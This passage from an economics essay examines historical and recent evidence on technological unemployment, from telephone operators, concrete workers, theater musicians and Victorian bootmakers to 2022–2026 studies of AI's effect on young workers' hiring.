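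Their evidence has limits. A book count measures the arrival of a technology, not how many employers adopted it. Publishers may also release more technology books when they expect business to improve, so the books would predict rising employment even if technology didn't cause it. The estimates are imprecise because they use only 41 years of data, and an average over the whole period could hide a few years in which machines reduced employment. Alexopoulos and Cohen partly checked for this by allowing the years 1934 to 1939 to differ from the rest, and their results hardly changed.

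They also took their results as support for Cole and Ohanian's view that New Deal policies had slowed the recovery, since new technology should have been creating jobs. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The finding that technology did not reduce employment is equally consistent with job losses caused by weak construction or too little spending. Their results are also averages for broad parts of the economy, so they do not show what happened to workers whose jobs machines took over. That would require evidence from particular occupations and plants.

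### Why the debate ended

Alexopoulos and Cohen counted how many *New York Times* articles used the phrase "technological unemployment" in each decade.

| Decade | Articles |
|---|---|
| 1920s | 13 |
| 1930s | 355 |
| 1940s | 63 |
| 1960s | 61 |
| 1970s | 10 |

Evidence against the more extreme claims was already available in the 1930s. The economist Meredith Givens estimated that mechanization accounted for at most 10 to 15 percent of unemployment, and blamed the rest on "idle machines rather than the busy machines". At the 1933 level of unemployment, that share would have been between 1.3 and 1.9 million people, which would make mechanization a serious problem but not the main cause of the Depression. Givens's estimate did not end the argument, and Kaplan's coal-mine example shows why any such percentage was hard to defend.

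In his history of the debate, Gregory Woirol concluded that economists never settled it with evidence. They turned to other questions after the war brought full employment and Keynes's theory gave them a different explanation for the Depression.

In *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000), a study of the public debate, the historian Amy Sue Bix describes how Americans' view of machines changed. By 1940 Americans were worried about the war abroad, and the machines that had "seemed to present a threat" during the Depression "came to represent a virtue". A factory that could build more aircraft with fewer workers now helped the country. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing her book for Econlib, adds that rising prosperity in the 1950s eased the conflict between workers and owners. He thinks Keynesian theory crowded out a question that still deserves attention.

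Full employment in the 1940s refuted the claim that industry would never again need so many workers, but it did not show how many of the unemployed in 1933 or 1937 had lost their jobs to machines, or how long those people would have waited for work without a war. The international comparisons that did most to establish the causes of the Depression came more than forty years after the debate faded. By then the fear of machines had already returned once, when factories and offices began to automate in the 1950s and 1960s.

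## Telephone operators, concrete workers and musicians: what modern studies find

The surveys of laid-off workers from 1928 to 1931 had no comparison group. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used census records of individual women to provide one for telephone operators. The economist Miguel Morin compared concrete plants where the price of electricity fell faster with plants where it fell more slowly.

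Feigenbaum and Gross studied *incumbents*, who already hold jobs in an occupation when a technology arrives, and *entrants*, who would have joined the occupation later. A woman working at a switchboard when her city changed to dial telephones was an incumbent. Her younger sister, who might have applied for the same job five years later, was a potential entrant.

### One city at a time

In 1920 operators connected most telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work became harder as the network grew, because the 1,001st subscriber to an exchange added 1,000 possible connections. AT&T, the parent company of the Bell telephone system, was the country's largest employer, and about half its workers were operators. Nearly all of them were white, American-born women, and most were under 26. Up to 40 percent left each year, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 percent of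 white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

A dial telephone sends electrical pulses that move switches at the exchange, so callers can connect their own calls. AT&T's engineers began recommending dial equipment for large cities in 1917, and by 1940 it served 60 percent of Bell telephones. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took only minutes. Afterward the company still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and preferred experienced women for this work.

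Similar cities often switched to dial telephones years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in December 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from AT&T's archives and local newspapers, reviewing more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities of no more than 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. By the 1940 census, 261 of these cities had switched.

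The researchers compared changes in cities that adopted dial with those over the same years in cities that had not. If the share of young working women employed as operators fell from 4 to 1 percent in the cities that adopted dial and rose from 4 to 4.5 percent in the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 3.5 percentage points. Longer schooling or a national slump would affect both groups, so neither would distort the result much.

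City size explained the telephone companies' choice of cities far better than anything else, and the researchers adjusted for it. Women's employment had also been changing at similar rates in both groups of cities before dial arrived. These facts reduce the risk that the comparison is misleading because the companies chose cities where other jobs for women were about to multiply. After a changeover, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

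### The women at the switchboards

Historians usually link people across censuses by name, which fails for women who changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had attached census records to their relatives. This gave them about 27,500 records of operators they could trace ten years later. They compared most of these women with neighbors of similar age and background who had other jobs, and then compared cities with and without dial service.

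| Operator's age at the first census | Still a telephone company operator ten years later | In any job ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 points | −3 to −4 points, uncertain |
| 21–25 | −7 to −8 points | About −3 points, uncertain |
| 26 and over | −12 to −14 points | About −7 points |

The table shows the effect of a changeover in percentage points. For every 100 operators over 25, a changeover left roughly 13 fewer working as operators and 7 fewer with any job. The effects on younger women were smaller, partly because most of them would have left anyway. Even where exchanges stayed manual, only about a quarter of all operators were still in the job a decade later.

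Leaving an occupation is not always a loss. *Melting Opportunities* (Haustein 2025) found that the spread of electric refrigerators made people in the ice trade about 11 percentage points more likely to leave it, but they could have left for a better job or for none. Among former telephone operators who were still working, a changeover made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 percentage points more likely, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Both figures use women's median earnings in each occupation in 1940, so they miss pay cuts within an occupation.

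Censuses taken ten years apart can also miss unemployment between them. A woman who spent eighteen months looking for work and then found a job would count as working at both. A small survey that the federal Women's Bureau published in 1933 gives some idea of what happened in between. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found jobs in other industries, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, had no recorded job. Many of the women had spent time unemployed, and many who found work earned less than before.

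### The young women who came later

Young women entering the workforce did much better. In cities that adopted dial, the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed. The shares who were married or in school did not clearly change either. Other occupations grew by about as much as telephone work shrank.

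| Occupation | Change per 1,000 working women aged 16–25 |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −15 |
| Restaurant workers | +8 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +5 |
| Beauty parlor workers | +1 |

Secretarial jobs paid about as well as switchboard jobs, but restaurant jobs paid less. The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, moved mainly toward restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent. Young white women's share of office and restaurant jobs did not rise, so they do not seem to have found work by pushing out other groups.

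The estimate for total employment is less precise than the estimate for operators. Its margin of error ranges from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, so it includes the 0.66-point fall that would mean none of the lost jobs had been replaced. The best estimate is still close to zero, and the growth in particular occupations supports it.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because other employers found uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with the telephone company for one. Paul Douglas's theory of compensation would suggest that the new jobs came from cheaper telephone calls, but they did not. Telephone companies usually raised their charges when they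 introduced dial, and the new equipment saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

That explanation is plausible, but the case for it rests partly on ruling out alternatives, and the wage data are too imprecise to exclude a 10 percent change in either direction. If wages fell, employers may have hired more women because they cost less, as Nicholas Kaldor would have expected.

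Young women's employment did fall after a changeover in cities where the early Depression was most severe. Employers with few customers had little reason to create office jobs, even when more typists were available.

National totals hide most of this. The table divides the industry's operators into two groups, using shares that Feigenbaum and Gross report.

| Operators in the telephone industry | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
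|---|---|---|---|
| White, American-born women aged 16–25 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| All others | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |

During the 1930s the total number of operators fell by 16 percent, but the number of young women among them fell by 61 percent. Most of the other operators were older women, and their number rose. The linked records show that many older operators in cities with dial still lost their jobs. The national figure includes cities that kept manual exchanges, as well as the long-distance work that remained everywhere.

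### Cheap electricity and concrete

Morin's *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption* examines whether concrete makers used cheaper electricity to produce more or to employ fewer people between 1929 and 1935. A typical plant had about 13 workers, many of them laborers, and electric machinery could do some of their work. A 1929 advertisement for a mixer claimed that one man could use it to do the work of six, but guaranteed only that it would halve labor costs.

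Comparing electricity prices with employment would not reveal the effect of the machines, because a local slump could reduce demand for both electricity and concrete. Prices and jobs would then fall together even if no plant bought a mixer. Morin therefore used differences in electricity prices that came from how power stations worked and had nothing to do with local business.

Hydroelectric stations already captured about 90 percent of the energy in falling water, which left engineers little to improve. Coal-fired stations captured only about 25 percent of the energy in their fuel, and better boilers and higher steam pressure were raising that share. Electricity therefore became cheaper faster in states that relied on coal, such as New Jersey, than in states that relied on water power, such as California. The analysis had two steps:

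1. Morin used each state's reliance on coal in 1927 to predict how much its electricity price would fall by 1937.
2. He compared these predictions with what happened at 630 concrete plants that operated in both 1929 and 1935.

For example, the first step might predict that electricity prices would fall by 20 percent in a coal state and 10 percent in a hydroelectric state. If plant employment then fell by 45 percent in the coal state and 40 percent in the other, the method would attribute the extra five percentage points to the larger fall in electricity prices. The slump began in 1929, so it could not have changed how much coal a state used in 1927.

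Concrete suits this method because plant owners were unlikely to have chosen locations for cheap power. Concrete is heavy, and ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so plants have to be near their customers. The comparison could still be misleading if coal and hydroelectric states differed in other ways. For instance, dam building might have increased demand for concrete in hydroelectric states and protected jobs there. When Morin left out plants within 50 miles of a dam under construction, the estimated effect on employment was similar, although coal use then predicted electricity prices less reliably.

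Where electricity prices fell faster, concrete plants installed more electric horsepower per worker, needed less labor for each ton and charged less, but they did not sell significantly more concrete. Morin calculates that cheaper electricity explains about 15 percent of the fall in employment. The rest had other causes, including the slump. Morin's figure covers jobs in one industry, whereas Meredith Givens's similar estimate was a share of national unemployment.

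The effects were larger where the Depression was deeper. Morin divided the plants by how far the value of farm crops had fallen in their counties. In the harder-hit half, cheaper electricity clearly reduced employment. In the other half, plants also installed more horsepower per worker, but the effect on jobs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Morin suggests that firms used the slump as a chance to reorganize and dismiss workers. Weak demand could have had the same result without such a plan, because a plant with few orders cannot use a better mixer to expand. Because the slump was so severe, Morin regards the study's average effects as an upper limit for normal times.

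### Why concrete cannot settle the national question

The study is good evidence that a labor-saving technology reduced employment in the industry that adopted it. It cannot show that total employment fell, because it covers only 630 plants and would miss any jobs that builders created by spending their savings elsewhere. Jobs making electric motors might also have been in a different state, where the comparison would miss them or count them in the wrong group.

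Buyers of other products may have responded differently. Few people would put up a building because concrete had become a little cheaper, especially during a collapse in construction. But cheaper electricity also made refrigerators cheaper to run, and their sales grew rapidly in the 1930s. A similar study of refrigerator factories could have found that electricity created jobs.

Morin (2016), in *The labour market consequences of technology adoption*, argues that concrete was fairly representative because its electricity use was near the middle for all industries. This makes it more likely that other industries could save labor as concrete did. But the effect on jobs also depends on how customers respond to lower prices, and similar electricity use does not show that this response would be the same in other industries.

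In later work using linked census records from 1920 and 1930, Morin's preliminary finding was that electrification pushed workers, especially laborers, into new occupations, but that they found higher-paying jobs. These workers were looking for work in the prosperous 1920s, whereas the concrete workers lost their jobs in the Depression. The contrast suggests that the state of the economy affected how displaced workers fared, but different samples and methods might also explain it.

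### Theater musicians and sound film

Movie theaters had employed orchestras and organists to accompany silent films. Sound was a novelty in *The Jazz Singer* in 1927, but it had taken over almost the entire film industry by 1930, according to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018). One recording could accompany a film in thousands of theaters, so theater owners no longer had to pay musicians at every show. Time's *Music* (1929) reported that about 2,000 American theaters had sound equipment by May 1929.

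Some musicians lost their jobs with little warning. In November 1928, Variety (1928) listed 19 theaters in and around New York where the Loew chain had dismissed its musicians and organists. Most of the players had not found other work, and some hoped the chain would reverse the decision overnight.

The best national count, quoted in *The Birth of the Talkies*, comes from the August 1931 issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly journal. Movie theaters employed about 20,000 musicians in 1928, and 9,885 of them, or about half, lost their jobs during the two years when sound film spread fastest, although sound replaced silent film almost completely. The count doesn't show how many of the displaced musicians remained unemployed.

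Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, estimated in 1929 that 10,000 musicians were out of work, which was close to the later official count of jobs lost. Other claims were much less accurate. In September 1928, the Waipawa Mail, a New Zealand newspaper, carried a forecast that 50,000 more American musicians would soon lose their jobs, more than twice as many as movie theaters employed. The Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported that sound films had put most of 140,000 American and Canadian musicians out of work, which would be over 70,000 people. The reporter had probably confused the whole profession with the part that played in movie theaters.

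The same article estimated that 400 musicians recorded film music in New York and Hollywood. If that is right, the studios employed about one musician for every 25 the theaters dismissed. Higher ticket sales would not have added many studio jobs, because a studio could supply more theaters without hiring a second orchestra.

The union tried to persuade audiences to demand live music. In 1929 it placed advertisements in some 600 newspapers. The advertisements, as Time described them, showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog. The union formed the Music Defense League the next year and spent more than $500,000 on advertising, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. In St. Louis, musicians protested with loudspeaker trucks and gave an outdoor concert so people could compare live and "mechanical" music, according to *Labor Troubles*.

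The New York local picketed theaters and printed 50,000 buttons. It insisted in a letter, quoted in Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, that the musicians were "displaced not by machine" but by owners who wanted larger profits. The owners did choose to dismiss them, but sound equipment made that choice profitable. Harvard Business Reports (1930) noted that sound films had weakened musicians' bargaining power in San Francisco and elsewhere, because a strike could no longer silence a theater.

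Nobody appears to have followed these musicians as Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators. The slump may have caused some of the dismissals, since it began while theaters were still installing sound. But it cannot explain the early losses, because the Loew dismissals came almost a year before the stock market crash.

### Speed, demand and who lost

| Occupation | Speed | Response of demand | Who bore the loss |
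|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Minutes in a small city, but about 60 years across the Bell system | Telephone charges usually rose; other employers hired more young women | Mainly older incumbents |
| Concrete workers | Gradual, measured over six years | Concrete became cheaper, but sales did not clearly rise | Plant workers, though their later careers are unclear |
| Theater musicians | About half the jobs in two years, nationwide | Theaters needed far fewer musicians however many tickets they sold | Incumbents |

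A single telephone exchange switched to dial faster than the film industry switched to sound, but only a few cities adopted dial in a given year. Each local job market therefore usually had to absorb the operators from just one exchange, while little changed in most of the country. Some operators moved elsewhere. A violinist had less to gain from moving, because theaters in other cities were installing sound too.

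Dial service spread slowly, largely for reasons of cost and organization. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s and ask why AT&T took nearly a century to finish adopting it. In large cities, dialing required changes to telephones, directories and numbering throughout the network, whereas a theater owner could install sound equipment without waiting for other theaters.

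Speed matters because people leave every occupation each year to retire or take other jobs. If an employer stops hiring, then:

dismissals needed = fall in jobs − workers who leave anyway

In an occupation that 5 percent of workers leave each year, a hiring freeze reduces 100 jobs to about 90 in two years. Cutting them to 50, as theaters did, would require dismissing about 40 of the remaining workers. Telephone operators left much faster, but a manual exchange needed a full staff until the night it closed, so the company could not let their number shrink during the years of preparation. The women most likely to stay were the older ones who had made a career of the work.

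### Bootmakers who were never hired

With the same 5 percent leaving each year, an occupation that stopped recruiting would lose nearly two-thirds of its workers in twenty years without dismissing anyone. Something like this happened to hand bootmakers in Victorian England. The economic historian Hillary Vipond began studying them because, according to *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond 2020), nobody had measured how many workers the nineteenth century's new machines had left temporarily unemployed.

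England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Later that decade, manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather. Workers using the new methods could make more than four times as much as before, and in at least one district thousands of bootmakers went on strike for over a year to keep the machines out.

Vipond used more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911 to count jobs by task instead of by industry. This method separates a cordwainer, who made shoes by hand, from a machinist in a shoe factory. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reports Vipond's finding that 152,000 craft shoemaking jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. The industry still employed about 213,000 people in 1911, because people bought more boots as prices fell. An industry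 total would show a net loss of only a few thousand jobs and hide the disappearance of most of the craft.

Few established bootmakers lost their jobs. The craft shrank because young men stopped entering it as older men left. This gradual decline was possible because machines spread slowly enough and demand for boots lasted well enough. Vipond told Platypus Economics that faster change would probably have been harder on the older workers.

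A bootmaker who kept his job sewing boots by hand may still have earned less, because he had to compete with factories that used much less labor. Occupation counts cannot show whether his income fell, and a census taken every ten years misses shorter spells without work. The finding about young men may also not apply to the binders, many of them women, who sewed the upper parts of shoes by hand. The Economic History Society's *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* reports that the number of binders fell sharply.

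The effect on entrants is harder to judge, because the number of missing apprentices does not show whether young men who did not become bootmakers took better jobs, worse ones or none. Hand bootmakers had worked all over England, but Northamptonshire and Leicestershire gained nearly half of the new jobs, so young men in other counties might have had to move away to enter the same industry.

Gradual mechanization did not protect workers in every craft. Hand spinning had employed about 700,000 people in Britain, and after factories took over, unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s, according to an article in Past & Present. The bootmakers' example therefore shows what can happen when machines spread gradually and customers buy much more, not what usually happens.

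Isador Lubin surveyed dismissed workers, so his method would have found few bootmakers. Researchers can detect the young people who never entered an occupation only by comparing how many it hires with how many it would otherwise have hired, as economists now do for young workers and AI.

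## What studies of AI and employment show so far

Most economists who study AI and jobs compare employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four years later, U.S. unemployment is low, at 4.0 percent according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is slightly below Lebergott's figure for 1928, the year the phrase "technological unemployment" appeared. But hiring has been weak, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

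*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a quarter of American workplaces and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms now use AI. These figures come from a Census Bureau survey in which businesses report whether they use AI in any part of their work. A shop where one bookkeeper drafts letters with a chatbot therefore counts the same as a company that uses AI for most of its customer service.

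Economists have studied AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations, age groups and firms that they expect AI to have affected to different degrees. National totals cannot show this effect, for the same reason they could not settle the argument about machines in 1928.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

An occupation's *exposure* to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure job losses. An accountant whose software drafts every report might lose their job, take on more clients or work fewer hours.

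Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment changes across the groups.

| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
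|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | about −11% |

If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had grown like that of other young workers, every 100 jobs would have become 110. Instead, they became 89, which is 19 percent fewer than 110. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The first version of the study reported 13 percent, but it used a different calculation, so comparing that figure with the 19 percent exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

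Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, in exposed occupations as much as in others. Vipond found a similar pattern among Victorian bootmakers, whose craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. Base salaries have hardly diverged between exposed and less exposed occupations, although the payroll figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

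Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic classifies each conversation by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, but did not fall consistently where it mostly helped. This is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. The evidence is still indirect, since work that is easy to hand to a chatbot may also be easy to send abroad or to drop.

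### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Several other changes could have reduced the hiring of young office workers at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of research, including software development.

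The over-hiring and the tax change should have mainly affected programmers and technology companies, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, then technology firms. The gap hardly changed. They tested other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

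| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, too uncertain to rule out zero |

Interest rates appear to explain almost none of the difference. However, the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries such as construction, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices.

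Adjusting for education makes a much larger difference, but the payroll records are not enough to determine whether the smaller, adjusted estimate of 9 points is better than the larger one. If employers lost interest in recent graduates because the pandemic had disrupted their schooling, hiring would fall in the most exposed occupations even if AI had no effect, because those occupations employ many graduates. The smaller estimate would then be closer to the truth. But if AI is especially good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate is better.

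Offshoring, another possible cause, can explain at most part of the pattern. Jobs that people can do from home can often move abroad, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations exposed to AI also did worse among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

The timing is harder to explain with AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall came before ChatGPT and only reversed the pandemic gain. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, from Brookings, describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations also began to drop in 2022. Something other than ChatGPT evidently started the decline. But the decline continued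 for more than three years after the pandemic gain had disappeared, even while interest rates were falling for part of that time, so a return to normal cannot explain the remaining 17 points.

The ADP sample also includes more large firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The survey's margin of error included zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed occupations doing better than others. The 19 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence about white-collar businesses, but not about young Americans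 as a whole.

### Government records and household surveys

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) checked the pattern using government records that link employers to their workers, rather than data from one payroll company's clients. These records do not list occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments. As in the ADP records, this was mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

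Hiring in these industries dropped almost immediately after the release, before most firms could have redesigned junior jobs around a chatbot. Some employers may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work later. Something other than AI may also have reduced hiring at the same time.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau study, follows new graduates by major. It estimates that graduates in the most exposed majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, which may explain why pay looks stable in the ADP records. A marketing graduate who becomes a waiter earns less, but the salaries of people still working in marketing do not change.

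Unemployment surveys are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly Current Population Survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They expected any effect to be easiest to see then, because graduates look for their first jobs in summer and many more workplaces had started using AI. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

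Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had been reducing hiring gradually since 2022, the earlier figures would already include some of its effect, and the comparison would show only the effect added in 2026. The survey also covers few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. Someone who took a restaurant job after failing to find office work would count as employed.

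Among workers of all ages, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and slightly more, 0.85 points, for the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University. This is good evidence that experienced workers in exposed occupations have not lost jobs on a large scale. But the Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so the comparison leaves out anyone still looking for their first job.

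The Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, blames young workers' difficulties on a general slump in hiring. Its *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less exposed to AI. A general slump probably explains part of the problem, because people looking for a first job suffer most when employers stop recruiting. But it does not explain why young workers in exposed occupations have done worse than other young workers. Graduates who cannot find office jobs may also compete with people without degrees for other work, which would spread the effects of AI to both groups.

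Some employers report hiring more young people. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarizes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior managers by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46 percent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 percent said they had reduced it. Because these percentages count employers, they don't show whether the total number of entry-level hires rose. If 46 small firms each hired two more graduates and 13 large ones each hired 20 fewer, the total would fall by 168. The figures also don't show whether employers that had not explored using AI increased their hiring by more or by less.

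### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

Most of the American studies compare occupations that could use AI with occupations that could not, without data on which employers actually used it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, collected such data by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, accounting and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records of pay, hours and occupations through December 2024.

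Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who were neither encouraged to use them nor did so. Official records show that the higher-paid workers already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the gap in a survey taken at one time could be mistaken for an effect of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes in pay and hours, and found no difference between users and non-users. Their margin of error rules out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

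Employment also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. As in the United States, young people's share of jobs in the exposed occupations had declined. It fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent, and the fall was similar whether or not employers encouraged AI. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged it, and the data are consistent with a resulting fall of at most about 0.33 points at those workplaces. Across all workplaces, that comes to 0.14 points (43 percent of 0.33), so adoption could explain less than a quarter of the decline.

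The result is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms bought chatbots and then stopped hiring juniors, but weaker evidence against a wider effect of AI. Suppose two firms each usually hire ten graduates a year. One adopts chatbots and hires eight. The other expects to adopt them soon and also hires eight. A comparison of the two firms would show no effect, although together they hired four fewer graduates. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects are small, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users reported that AI had not affected their earnings. However, they surveyed people with jobs, so the survey missed graduates who had not been hired.

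At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupations since 2022, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. People often change occupations to earn more, so the chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

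### Tracking the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has looked for signs of AI's effects in the *occupational mix*, the share of workers in each occupation. Suppose office jobs fall from 30 to 27 percent of employment, service jobs rise from 50 to 53 percent, and factory jobs stay at 20 percent. Then 3 percent of workers would have to change occupations to restore the old mix. A technology that was rapidly eliminating office jobs should make this percentage rise unusually fast.

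In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the Lab's researchers described their first results, which showed a mostly stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reports that they also examined how long people from exposed occupations stayed unemployed, and quotes their conclusion that there was "not major disruption at an economy-wide level". The Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

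This method would detect a rapid collapse in the number of programmers or clerks, but not a change in who holds those jobs. If a software company hires ten experienced programmers instead of ten 23-year-olds, the number of programmers is the same. A change in the mix of occupations would not prove that jobs had disappeared, because people may leave an occupation for better work.

Occupational totals hide differences by sex as well as age. Smith (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree. The ADP records also show a steeper fall in employment among young women than among young men.

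### Fewer young hires and little change in the total

The payroll study and the national totals are compatible because the group with the clearest losses is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so these young, highly exposed workers were less than 6 percent of the sample. If their employment had grown by 10 percent instead of falling by 11 percent, total employment would have been only about 1.2 percent higher. Growth among other workers can easily hide a difference of that size over three and a half years.

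The true loss may be smaller still, because some of the people who were not hired in exposed occupations found other work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but ten people take jobs in the less exposed group instead of the exposed one. The exposed group then employs 20 fewer young people than the less exposed group, although total employment is unchanged.

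| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young people in exposed occupations | 100 | 90 |
| Young people in less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Suppose exposed occupations and other occupations each employ 100 people, and ten people move from the first group to the second. Employment in exposed occupations is then 18 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (90/110 = 0.82), even though nobody is out of work, because the comparison counts each of the ten people twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The actual changes for young workers in the ADP sample are similar, at −11 percent in exposed occupations and +10 percent in others. But the exposed occupations had more young workers to begin with, so young people's total employment fell by about 2 percent, while every older group's grew. The 19 percent gap is a sign that young people's opportunities have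 changed, but it does not mean that 19 percent of them lost work.

These figures also do not show whether the new jobs were as good as the old ones. When dial telephones replaced switchboards, young women found work in restaurants and offices, and some of those jobs paid less. The fall in earnings among graduates from exposed majors suggests that something similar may be happening now.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

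Companies' own explanations for layoffs are more direct evidence but less reliable. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, keeps its own monthly count of announced job cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates all layoffs and discharges by surveying employers.

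| Measure | People per month |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, average for AI layoffs | about 5,000 |
| Challenger, AI cuts in May 2026 (a record) | 38,579 |
| Challenger, AI cuts in October 2026 | 1,265 |
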